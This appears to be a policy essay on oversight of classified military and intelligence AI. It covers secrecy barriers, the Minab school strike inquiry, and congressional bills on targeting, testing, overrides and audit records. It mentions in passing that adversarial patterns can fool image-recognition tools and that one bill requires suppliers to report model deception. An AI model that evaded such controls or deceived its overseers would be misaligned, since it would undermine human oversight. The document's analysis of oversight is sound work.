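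Congress may take years to act, and agencies are already using the models. In the meantime, the Pentagon could write its own limits into its contracts by listing the tasks for which it has tested each model and requiring a senior official to approve any other task. Officials would then decide how each model is used, and a reviewer could check that use against the list. But a later secretary could remove the list from the next contract without anyone else's approval.

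## How can outsiders scrutinise classified AI?

Even if the Pentagon listed the tasks it had tested each model for, most of the list would probably be secret, along with the test results. A reviewer with the right clearance could read them, but journalists, judges and people the software has wrongly flagged face several barriers, and after overcoming one they usually face another.

### The barriers

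Officials grade secrets by how much damage their release could do, from "confidential" up to "top secret". To see a secret, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a work-related need for the information. Agencies put their most sensitive programmes in compartments with separate access lists, so an auditor with a top-secret clearance may not know that a particular targeting tool exists. For a few Pentagon programmes, the law lets the defence secretary inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee.

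Presidents set most classification rules by executive order. President Obama's 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of the law or avoid embarrassment, but the agency that might be embarrassed usually makes the initial decision. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that Congress should write its own classification law (Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*).

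The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, with nine exemptions. One covers properly classified material. Another covers information protected by other statutes, such as a 1959 law that protects almost any information about the NSA's activities. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Judges may inspect disputed documents in private, but they often accept a sworn statement from the agency instead.

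To sue, the passenger whom the invented border tool flagged would first have to show that the tool affected her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers and human-rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't prove that the government would intercept their messages. The government had assured the justices that it would notify defendants if it used such evidence against them, but prosecutors had not been doing so consistently. Travellers can also struggle to find out whether they were singled out. According to the ACLU and Brennan Center, Americans on the No Fly List can get confirmation that they are on it, though the government may withhold its reasons. People on other watchlists, or flagged by risk-scoring software at the border, cannot get even that confirmation.

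If she proves that the tool flagged her, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when its release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern doctrine in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows asked for the accident report on a bomber crash. The Air Force argued that the report would reveal secrets about the aircraft and its mission, and the justices upheld the claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment, although an appeals court decided in 2005 that the Air Force had not committed fraud. The privilege can also end a case. An appeals court agreed that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of NSA interception to pursue a lawsuit, but dismissed the suit in 2021 because the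 NSA could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

A company's trade secrets can stay hidden even after the government has declassified everything else. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Guariglia warned that when agencies buy commercial AI, trade secrecy combines with government secrecy to shut out plaintiffs and independent auditors.

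The last barrier to scrutiny is the model itself. An investigator can read a hand-written rule that adds ten points for a ticket bought with cash, but a neural network calculates its score from millions or billions of numbers that have no obvious individual meaning. A language model can offer an explanation when asked, but this may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

### Deeks's double black box

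In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former legal adviser in the Biden White House, explores how these barriers combine. The outer box is government secrecy. The public can't see inside, so it relies on congressional committees, judges and inspectors general, who mostly ask officials to justify a decision and then check the answer against the facts and the law. The inner box is the AI. An official who acted on a model's score may not know what produced it, so overseers can have full access and still get no proper explanation. Secrecy also keeps out the university researchers who would normally study such a model. Deeks worries that it will become harder to tell whether national security decisions are lawful and competent, and to hold anyone responsible for them.

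One possible reply is that human judgement is opaque too. An analyst may be unable to say why a compound looked suspicious, and nobody can make her judge it again a thousand times with one detail changed, as a tester can with a model. AI may therefore be easier to examine than an analyst's intuition, provided that testers have access to it. Secrecy, the outer of Deeks's two boxes, thus seems a bigger problem than the opacity of the AI itself.

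In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks proposed that Congress adopt a statute for high-risk national security AI similar to the one for covert action. Before the CIA secretly intervenes in another country, the president must approve the operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. A president who had to approve an AI system this way would want lawyers and engineers to examine it first, and the committees would at least learn that it exists.

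The model has known weaknesses. In extraordinary circumstances, a president may at first tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action. Malik and colleagues write that no committee heard about Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, before it was used. Presidential approval also works only for a short list of systems, since no president could seriously consider the hundreds of AI uses the Pentagon has counted. The model would also be better at preventing a reckless programme than at catching a mistake in an ordinary one. Congress would not have learned from a notice about Maven that one entry in a target database was out of date.

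In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argued that technology companies, local governments and foreign allies can also act as checks on secret programmes, because they sometimes see what the public can't. The Anthropic dispute suggests that companies are a weak check. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for objecting, and Anthropic did not know how the military had used its model.

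### The case for secrecy

The government's best argument for secrecy is that harmless details can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an agency publishes a contract for speech recordings in one rural dialect, a job advertisement for linguists who speak it, and an audit reporting that a translation tool performs poorly on mobile-phone calls. Each seems harmless alone, but a foreign government could infer from all three that somebody is listening to phones in a particular province. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on its mind-control experiments. The justices reasoned that judges are poorly placed to guess what a foreign intelligence service already knows.

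AI arguably strengthens the case for secrecy. A human analyst who learns that the enemy is hiding launchers under hay will start checking haystacks the next day, while a model may keep missing them until someone retrains it. Researchers have fooled image-recognition software with printed patterns that a person would ignore, and such attacks get easier as the attacker learns more about the model. A detailed test report could therefore show an enemy how to defeat the system. Publication is also irreversible, whereas officials who have kept something secret for too long can still release it.

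The mosaic theory has no obvious limit, since almost any fact might reveal a secret when combined with others. Asking what an enemy could do with a particular disclosure helps to set one.

| Disclosure | Case for secrecy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources, alert thresholds, conditions in which a tool fails | Strong | An enemy could evade or deceive the tool |
| People and places under current surveillance | Strong | They could hide or destroy evidence |
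| The existence of a method that nobody outside suspects | Usually strong | Knowing that it is possible may be enough to defeat it |
| A broad error rate for a whole class of tools | Mixed | It reveals little about when a tool fails, but a poor score may encourage evasion |
| The purpose of a system that officials have already described, and the rules for it | Weak | The enemy already knows that it exists |
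| Yearly totals of waivers | Weak | A total identifies no system |
| The causes of a past strike | Weak, except for sources and current flaws | The enemy saw the result |

The government's disclosures support the weaker ratings. Two weeks into the war with Iran, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference how Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications, chose the best-placed unit for a strike and suggested plans of attack (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*). The sworn statement about Grok's part in striking 2,000 targets was the most surprising disclosure, because the administration made it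 while defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in a lawsuit (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

To deter an enemy, officials can reasonably advertise a capability while concealing its flaws, but the public then hears mostly about speed and success. After these statements, the government can hardly argue that describing Maven's purpose would be dangerous, though it can still argue for hiding the conditions in which Maven fails.

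### What partial disclosure can show

Reviewers with clearances avoid most of the mosaic problem because the details never reach the public. They can compare an agency's claims with its test data, as the privacy board did with phone records. Under a 2015 law, the surveillance court can also appoint cleared outside lawyers and technical experts to question the government's account. But everyone else has to trust what these reviewers report.

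A public report with a classified annex lets readers examine part of the material for themselves, and it works well for rules and conclusions. But the annex may contain exceptions that change the meaning of the public part. This could be true of the unpublished annex that NSPM-11 ordered. Congress could address this with little effort by having a cleared reviewer publicly certify that the unclassified text is not misleading.

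Published numbers are useful if readers know what the numbers measure. The yearly totals of FBI searches under Section 702 fell steeply, and readers could ask about the drop. The 2024 Framework's public count of waivers would have been less informative, because it would have counted a waiver for a scheduling tool the same as one for a terrorist-screening tool. For a targeting system, the share of suggestions that operators reject would be more informative than the number of systems in use, and publishing it as a yearly average would give an enemy little help.

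Agencies could also release more of what they already have. The ACLU and Brennan Center cited estimates that between 50 and 90 per cent of classified documents could safely be made public. That range is too wide to be a good measurement, but the director of national intelligence at the time agreed that agencies classified too much. The two groups wanted declassification reviews to cover impact assessments and studies of whether AI tools work. Homeland Security and the FBI already have to publish privacy assessments of many systems, but they often do so late or not at all. Homeland Security also writes a much larger number of short preliminary analyses, which it does not publish. Declassification is slow, so an agency may have replaced a model several times before a document about it comes out. This delay matters less for legal interpretations, which can last for decades.

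Preserved logs let an investigator reconstruct events later, as the NSA's search logs did in 2016, though they don't inform the public directly. An agency has to decide before anything goes wrong to keep these logs in a form that the programme office can't edit. Even perfect logs won't show why a model gave a certain score, but an investigator with a saved copy of the model can rerun the case, changing one input at a time.

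Congressional briefings inform lawmakers, who can cut off a programme's funding. But lawmakers often hear only what officials choose to present, and few have staff who are both cleared for the programme and able to question an engineer. They also can't easily use what they learn in a public argument. Open hearings rely on outside witnesses, whose testimony lawmakers can use publicly. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that such witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Outside witnesses can describe a general danger but usually can't say whether it has happened inside a secret programme.

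Whistleblowers may be the only source for something an agency has not written down, such as an order to skip a test. An intelligence employee can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional committees. The law forbids retaliation, but intelligence employees mostly have to seek a remedy from other officials, not a court. Anyone who gives classified documents to a journalist risks prison. Since the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025, an employee might also doubt that the one who receives a complaint will keep the job long enough to pursue it.

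### What lawsuits for records have obtained

The ACLU has gone to court for records on intelligence AI, with modest results. In 2019 it sued the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration over facial recognition. By early 2023 it had obtained internal records about Janus, a project funded by the intelligence agencies' research arm to recognise faces in poor-quality video, including footage from street cameras and drones. The records showed that FBI and Pentagon officials had been more closely involved in the research than the public knew. They were valuable, but they concerned the origins of a technology and took the ACLU more than three years to get.

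In April 2024 the ACLU sued the NSA to obtain its studies and plans on AI, along with reports on how the technology affects civil liberties. When the ACLU and the Brennan Center wrote to the privacy board that July, they still had to rely largely on press reports, leaks and earlier records requests. If the NSA has since handed over error rates or test results for any tool, the ACLU does not appear to have published them.

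Other requesters have had more success with subjects further from current intelligence operations. EPIC won a ruling in 2019 that the National Security Commission on AI had to obey the records law, and then obtained many of its internal papers. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School received more than 200 military investigations into civilian harm from Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Their two-year study, described in Just Security, found recurring weaknesses in how the military investigates itself. Requests like these seem to work best for past events, when the answers come too late to change how an agency uses a particular tool.

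Outsiders can also study results without seeing secrets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The headline makes the stronger claim that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm". That doesn't prove the software caused the increase, especially since President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know which strikes used the software, and that is probably classified.

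### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows what outsiders can and cannot learn about a single event. It happened at about 10:45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were a lawful target (Just Security). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

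Outsiders used satellite images, videos and leaks to establish American responsibility in less than two weeks. No formal oversight body has yet done so in public. On 7 March Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school, according to ProPublica. By 11 March unnamed officials had told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026)).

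The official inquiry has been much slower to inform anyone. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, a practice the military uses to make investigators more independent (Al-Monitor (2026)). He did not name the general, who was independent of the command that ran the war but not of the department. The findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed more examination. In May the head of Central Command told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)).

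Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on 3 November, but the findings were still secret later that month.

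### Did AI contribute?

None of this establishes that AI played a part. In March, Central Command declined to say whether it had, citing the investigation. The reported use of Maven and Claude in the opening strikes doesn't show what either did with this target, one of more than 1,000 that day.

Early accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign thought the compound had probably been on a target list the United States compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search would have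 found the school. That is plausible but untested, and someone would have had to tell the software to search.

According to a later Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the people choosing targets never saw it because their systems were not connected. By August there were reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and Just Security noted that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. However, the press reports that O'Connor cites included over-reliance on AI among the causes.

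These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI could have contributed without choosing the school. Maven might have given an old database entry a high priority, making it look freshly checked. Or the software might have worked correctly but produced targets so fast that reviewers had no time to question this one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. AI may also have had no role, and officials may be blaming software for a mistake people made years earlier.

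An investigator could distinguish between these explanations with records that the Pentagon should have, if it kept them.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Full history of the site's database entry, including the 2019 note | Who last checked the site, and whether the error predated any AI |
| Maven's logs for the site | Whether the software suggested or ranked it, or only displayed it |
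| Requests to the language model and its answers | Whether a summary left out the school |
| Dates of the satellite images that reviewers saw | Whether they could have noticed the new walls and separate entrance |
| Records of the check in the last 48 hours | Whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images |
| Warnings about old intelligence, and the replies | Who decided to go ahead, and why |
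| Approval times for all targets that day | How long each reviewer had, and how often they rejected a target |

The last row matters because one bad decision is weak evidence of over-reliance. Over-reliance would be a poor explanation if reviewers spent an hour on each target and rejected a tenth of them, but a good one if they approved hundreds in a few minutes each and rejected none, even if people had supplied all of Maven's data on the school. The investigator should then rerun the saved software with the 2019 note included. If it still ranked the school as a target, connecting the databases better would not have been enough.

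Secrecy doesn't justify withholding all of this. Iran knows where the missile landed and what the building was. The Pentagon could disclose the sequence of decisions, the age of the intelligence and whether AI suggested the target, while keeping image sources and Maven's current flaws in an annex for Congress. It could also withhold the names of junior staff.

Investigators may already be unable to rerun the version of Claude that Maven was using on 28 February, because the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products by about 2 September. Unless someone preserved that version, its settings and the data available to it, they can read whatever logs survive but can't test what the model would have done with better information.

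## What would the bills before Congress require?

In 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to keep its targeting records, which anyone investigating the Minab strike would need. It was one of six Senate bills on military AI that year. The sponsors wanted statutes partly because a president can rescind executive rules without Congress, as Trump did with NSM-25 in the same week that three of the six bills appeared. To undo a statute, a president needs majorities in both chambers.

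Existing laws did not prevent the abrupt dismissal of the inspectors general or the cuts to Homeland Security's civil rights office. The value of the new bills therefore depends a good deal on who would check that the Pentagon obeys them.

### The six Senate bills

Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, is the narrowest. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to track people in the United States without a legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defense secretary could waive the restriction on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made errors no more often than trained people doing similar work.

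That condition is one of the few numerical tests in any of the bills, but it does not account for the number of targets. Just Security noted that American forces reportedly chose more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, about ten times what they could have processed before Maven. If human analysts get 4 per cent of targets wrong, they make four mistakes at 100 targets a day. Software with the same error rate would still pass the test while making 40 mistakes at 1,000 targets a day.

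Kirsten Gillibrand's broader bill would require senior Pentagon officials to approve each "high-consequence" use of AI and notify Congress. These uses include lethal targeting support, cyber operations and domestic surveillance. The bill would also ban most fully autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) lists four exceptions: systems whose operator selects the target, supervised local defence against mass attacks, interception of missiles, and non-lethal uses. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming any other fully autonomous weapon before the secretary could field it. Companies that supply frontier models would have to report security breaches within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour, such as deception, within seven days.

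Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense (RAIDA) Act. The bill would require that operators be able to monitor a system, notice unintended behaviour and switch it off (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). Axios reported in *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) that the manual override would be compulsory only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

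Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act has the most thorough testing rules. Testers would have to include a realistic civilian presence and examine how people and software work together. The rules would apply whichever purchasing route the Pentagon chose, so they would also cover the fast-track programmes that the operational test office mostly doesn't oversee.

In his own bill, Kelly tries to define what responsibility requires of a commander, including enough training to understand the setting in which a weapon operates. He also joined Tom Cotton, the only Republican among the sponsors, on a bill that would require the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes the skills of the people who use it, in which jobs this matters most, and what to do about it.

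In the table, a dash marks a subject on which published comparisons of the bills describe no specific rule.

| Bill | Testing | Reports and records | Prohibitions | Waivers and exceptions | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Throughout a system's life | Monitoring after deployment | Use without human oversight and an override, until the system is reliable enough | Exempt categories, including some weapons that the secretary finds safer than the alternatives, if Congress does not object | The Pentagon, with notice to Congress for some exemptions |
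| Schiff | Realistic settings with civilians, on every purchasing route | A store of incidents and failures; a named commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Limits on lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance | — | The Pentagon |
| Slotkin | Proof, for a waiver, that error rates are no worse than people's | A justification for each waiver | Nuclear launch, domestic tracking, lethal force without appropriate judgement | The secretary can waive the limit on lethal force | The defense secretary |
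| Gillibrand | Throughout a system's life | Audit records, notices to Congress, suppliers' incident reports | Nuclear launch, domestic surveillance, most fully autonomous weapons | Four exceptions, and delayed notice when disclosure would endanger security | Senior Pentagon officials, and Congress for new autonomous weapons |
| Kelly | Design and tests that help operators understand a system | Records of targeting decisions | Force without human responsibility | — | The Pentagon |
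| Kelly and Cotton | A study of AI's effects on operators | The study's findings | — | — | The Pentagon |

The last column lists the Pentagon in almost every row. Just Security observed that broad testing rules like those of Coons, Reed and Gillibrand don't necessarily specify what to test, what counts as a pass or who should do the evaluation. Gillibrand's joint resolution comes closest to giving the decision to someone outside the Pentagon, but members of Congress would vote largely on the basis of the Pentagon's own tests. No provision that Just Security describes assigns those tests to anyone outside the department.

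### The defence authorisation act for 2027

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so the sponsors hoped to add theirs to the annual defence authorisation act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, as MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. Slotkin expected the Senate committee's first draft to include her text, and she told NOTUS that this showed agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

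The Senate version draws on most of the six bills. Section 1647, which Arms Control Today traced largely to Coons and Reed, covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. The Pentagon would sort these systems into two tiers by the human judgement they need. It would review each system during design and again before fielding, update the legal review, and test it in realistic conditions, including its resistance to interference. Operators would train to question and override the system. The Senate version also adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions but dropped her waiver. Section 1653 requires regulations to keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

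The House version was looser. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would make the Pentagon rewrite Directive 3000.09 to cover software that supports or influences decisions about force, with rules on audit trails, testing, training and human intervention. Both sections came from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. NSPM-11 had already ordered a new edition of the directive, so section 1524 would matter mainly because it would set some of the contents in law, preventing a later secretary from quietly deleting the rule on audit trails.

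| Provision | Duty | Outside review or internal report? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647, reviews | Sort, review and legally vet each covered system | Internal review |
| Senate 1647, tests | Test in realistic conditions | Internal, though more independent if the operational test office judges the results |
| Senate 1647, incidents | Keep a repository of failures | Internal record, which an investigator could use later |
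| Senate 1653 | Issue regulations on the human chain of command | Neither; the secretary writes the rules |
| House 1502 | Run a programme for incident reports | Another internal report |
| House 1524 | Rewrite Directive 3000.09 | Neither; the Pentagon writes the policy and applies it |

Congress followed the same pattern a year earlier. The 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI, and one created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on the most advanced AI. Section 1061 probably informs outsiders most directly. It requires the Pentagon, each time it waives Directive 3000.09, to give the defence committees a description of the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration, as AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* explains. The committees can then question the waiver, but it doesn't need their consent.

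An incident repository could help commands learn from each other's failures. If a detector mistakes school buses for launchers in one command, another could find out before using it. But most of the Senate bills focus on technical failures, and few would specifically record civilian harm or cases where operators approved everything they saw. If Maven displayed an outdated database entry as designed, staff might not count that as a software failure.

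### The December compromise

The full House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text that negotiators had reached between the two chambers' versions. It still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The compromise authorises about $1.14 trillion and leaves out limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

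The first reports and summaries do not show what became of the four AI sections. *FY27 NDAA*, the one-page summary from the House Armed Services Committee's majority, says the bill will accelerate autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI, but one page omits nearly everything in a bill of this size. The missing Iran limits are a mildly discouraging sign for anyone who hoped negotiators would restrain the president, but they are weak evidence about AI, where the two versions overlapped much more.

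The compromise does include a provision for internal testers. Section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerns deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports. The Pentagon had recently removed the senior deputies and the website links to the reports. A deputy with a general's standing and a public report would probably improve oversight more than another incident form would, if the office also has enough staff to run its reviews.

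### What campaigners asked for

Three campaigners wrote to the armed services committees just before the House committee's vote, asking Congress to require that a human operator approve each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*). They were Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group; Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI policy who leads the AI Policy Network.

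They had an unexpected ally in Vice President Vance, who had just told Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers. Carson's group also cited its own poll, in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. The alternative in the question was to leave those decisions entirely to AI, so the result is weak evidence of which rule people would choose.

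The letter sets a stricter standard than the Senate text. Section 1647 defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. An officer who watches a swarm of drones choose its own targets, and can stop it, might meet that definition, but she would not meet the letter's standard because she never approved the targets. The difference matters most when the swarm acts faster than she can stop it.

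A House bill from July, by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Jacobs, takes a position between the two. It would accept human oversight, approval or a "human-in-the-loop". For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Requiring a second source is a good idea, but that source could also be wrong. An old target database compiled by people would qualify, and one may have been the source of the error at Minab.

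The Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce harm from war, was more concerned with who grants exceptions. Its adviser John Ramming Chappell told Responsible Statecraft for *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* that national security bills often include waivers, but that Congress should vote before the military uses AI that could kill civilians with little human involvement. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought that leaving "appropriate" undefined would make Slotkin's limit meaningless, and asked what penalties anyone would face for breaking these laws.

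González also objected that an official such as Emil Michael, a strong advocate of military AI, could approve Gillibrand's high-consequence uses. The 2024 coalition made the same complaint about agencies judging themselves, and he seems right on that point. Chappell's vote would at least move the decision outside the Pentagon. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include robust safety, ethical and legal safeguards in the final act.

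### Would the rules slow the military down?

The Pentagon's main objection concerns speed, and some of the bills' sponsors agree that speed matters. In the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) warn that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace, and that the United States could lose a decisive advantage if it fails to keep up. But they argue that "speed must be matched with care".

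The staff time needed to review targets carefully would depend on the rule. Katrina Manson's reporting on Maven put its capacity at 5,000 targets a day, a rate that Small Wars Journal considered impossible to reconcile with Gillibrand's bill. If a trained officer needed ten minutes to examine each target properly, 5,000 targets would take about 833 hours, or roughly 104 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of officers for one headquarters but a small number for the whole American military. Ten minutes would be too long for a missile launcher that will drive off in four, or for an incoming attack. Both Gillibrand and the House sponsors exempt missile defence for this reason.

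None of the proposals, however, addresses the pace of targeting. Airwars counted 17,000 targets struck by American and Israeli forces in 40 days in Iran, or about 425 a day. Just Security could find no provision on whether human reviewers can keep up with such a campaign. Congress could require the Pentagon to report the average time reviewers spend on each approval, which would show whether they were actually checking the targets and reveal little to an enemy.

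Approval by joint resolution, as Gillibrand proposes, would take longer than approval by any officer. Congress can take months to pass even an urgent bill, and an opponent could field a similar weapon in the meantime. That risk seems acceptable for a weapon that finds and attacks people without supervision, but harder to justify for an underwater drone that attacks only warships.

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight of planning software but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part would be loosening the limits as the technology improves. Two of the proposals provide for this. The House sponsors' rule on second sources would end after five years, and the RAIDA Act's override requirement would end when a system is reliable enough. The fixed date is easier to defend, because otherwise the Pentagon would decide when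 its own software is reliable enough.

### Words that are too narrow or too broad

A bad definition in a statute can do damage for years because a statute is harder to correct than a directive. S. 4656, a Senate bill, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. That definition leaves out Maven, which suggests targets to a person. The House's section 1524 includes Maven, but its phrase "materially influence" could also cover a weather forecast or a program that translates a captured document. If staff have to treat all of these as weapons, they will spend their time on paperwork for things like weather forecasts.

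Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine why planning software still needs rules. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check each other as they argue. A program that picks the targets, weapons and sequence of attack can replace that argument with a single answer that nobody can fully explain. Congress could therefore define the covered software by its task, such as nominating a target or estimating civilian deaths, and let the Pentagon write the technical details. Lawmakers pass a defence act every year, so they have regular chances to correct mistakes.

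### The commander in chief

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate the armed forces as well as to fund them, which supports rules on which weapons the military may field and how it must test them. A president could object that Congress may not tell the commander in chief how to fight. That objection has some force against a law that decides which building to strike, but much less against rules on weapons and testing. In 2015 Congress used the defence authorisation act to confine interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, which affects operations at least as directly as a testing rule.

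The bills also differ in what happens if Congress does nothing. Under the RAIDA Act, the Pentagon could use some exempt weapons if it notified Congress and Congress did not object. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that one chamber alone cannot overturn an executive decision. A binding objection would therefore probably have to pass both chambers and survive the president's veto, so the president would nearly always win. Under Gillibrand's proposal, the weapon would stay out of service unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, which raises no *Chadha* problem because it goes through the normal process for making law.

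Waivers present a similar choice. Without them, a commander facing an unforeseen attack might have to break the law or lose people. But under Slotkin's bill, the secretary who wants the weapon would also decide whether the circumstances were extraordinary and the error rate acceptable. The Senate version removed that waiver but kept the vague phrase "appropriate human judgment", which an official can interpret loosely without telling anybody. A narrow waiver that expires after 90 days and is sent to the committees with the test data might restrain the Pentagon more than an absolute but vaguely defined ban.

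### What the bills leave out

Even on targeting, the six bills mostly concern the decision to use force, though software may have shaped the case for a target weeks earlier by studying someone's movements or nominating a building. None of them systematically requires the Pentagon to assess the risk to civilians before deploying an AI system, or deals with investigations after a strike to which AI contributed. Kelly's bill would protect an office for reducing civilian harm but does not connect that office to the bill's AI rules.

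The bills cover intelligence analysis far less than weapons. Their bans on domestic surveillance could apply to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. But the rules for weapons would not cover a program that ranks intercepted calls from abroad, and an operator's power to override the program would not help if it ranked important calls too low for anyone to notice. The bills would barely cover the hypothetical border tool, because Homeland Security would run it, the defence bills regulate the Pentagon, and the tool's worst effects are missed flights and hours of questioning rather than strikes.

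Campaigners have sought limits on intelligence agencies separately. When Congress was considering whether to renew Section 702, a coalition that included the Brennan Center, CDT and EPIC, all signatories of the 2024 letter, asked it to require a warrant for reading Americans' communications and to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Rocco's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* described the coalition's fear that AI would make existing privacy violations harder to detect and easier to scale. These rules would limit the data that goes into the software but would not require agencies to disclose how often it is wrong.

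The compromise defence bill includes a separate Intelligence Authorization Act, which would be the natural place for a requirement to test analytical software and show the results to an outside reviewer. To cover the border tool as well, Congress would have to apply the requirement to every national security system, whichever department owns it.
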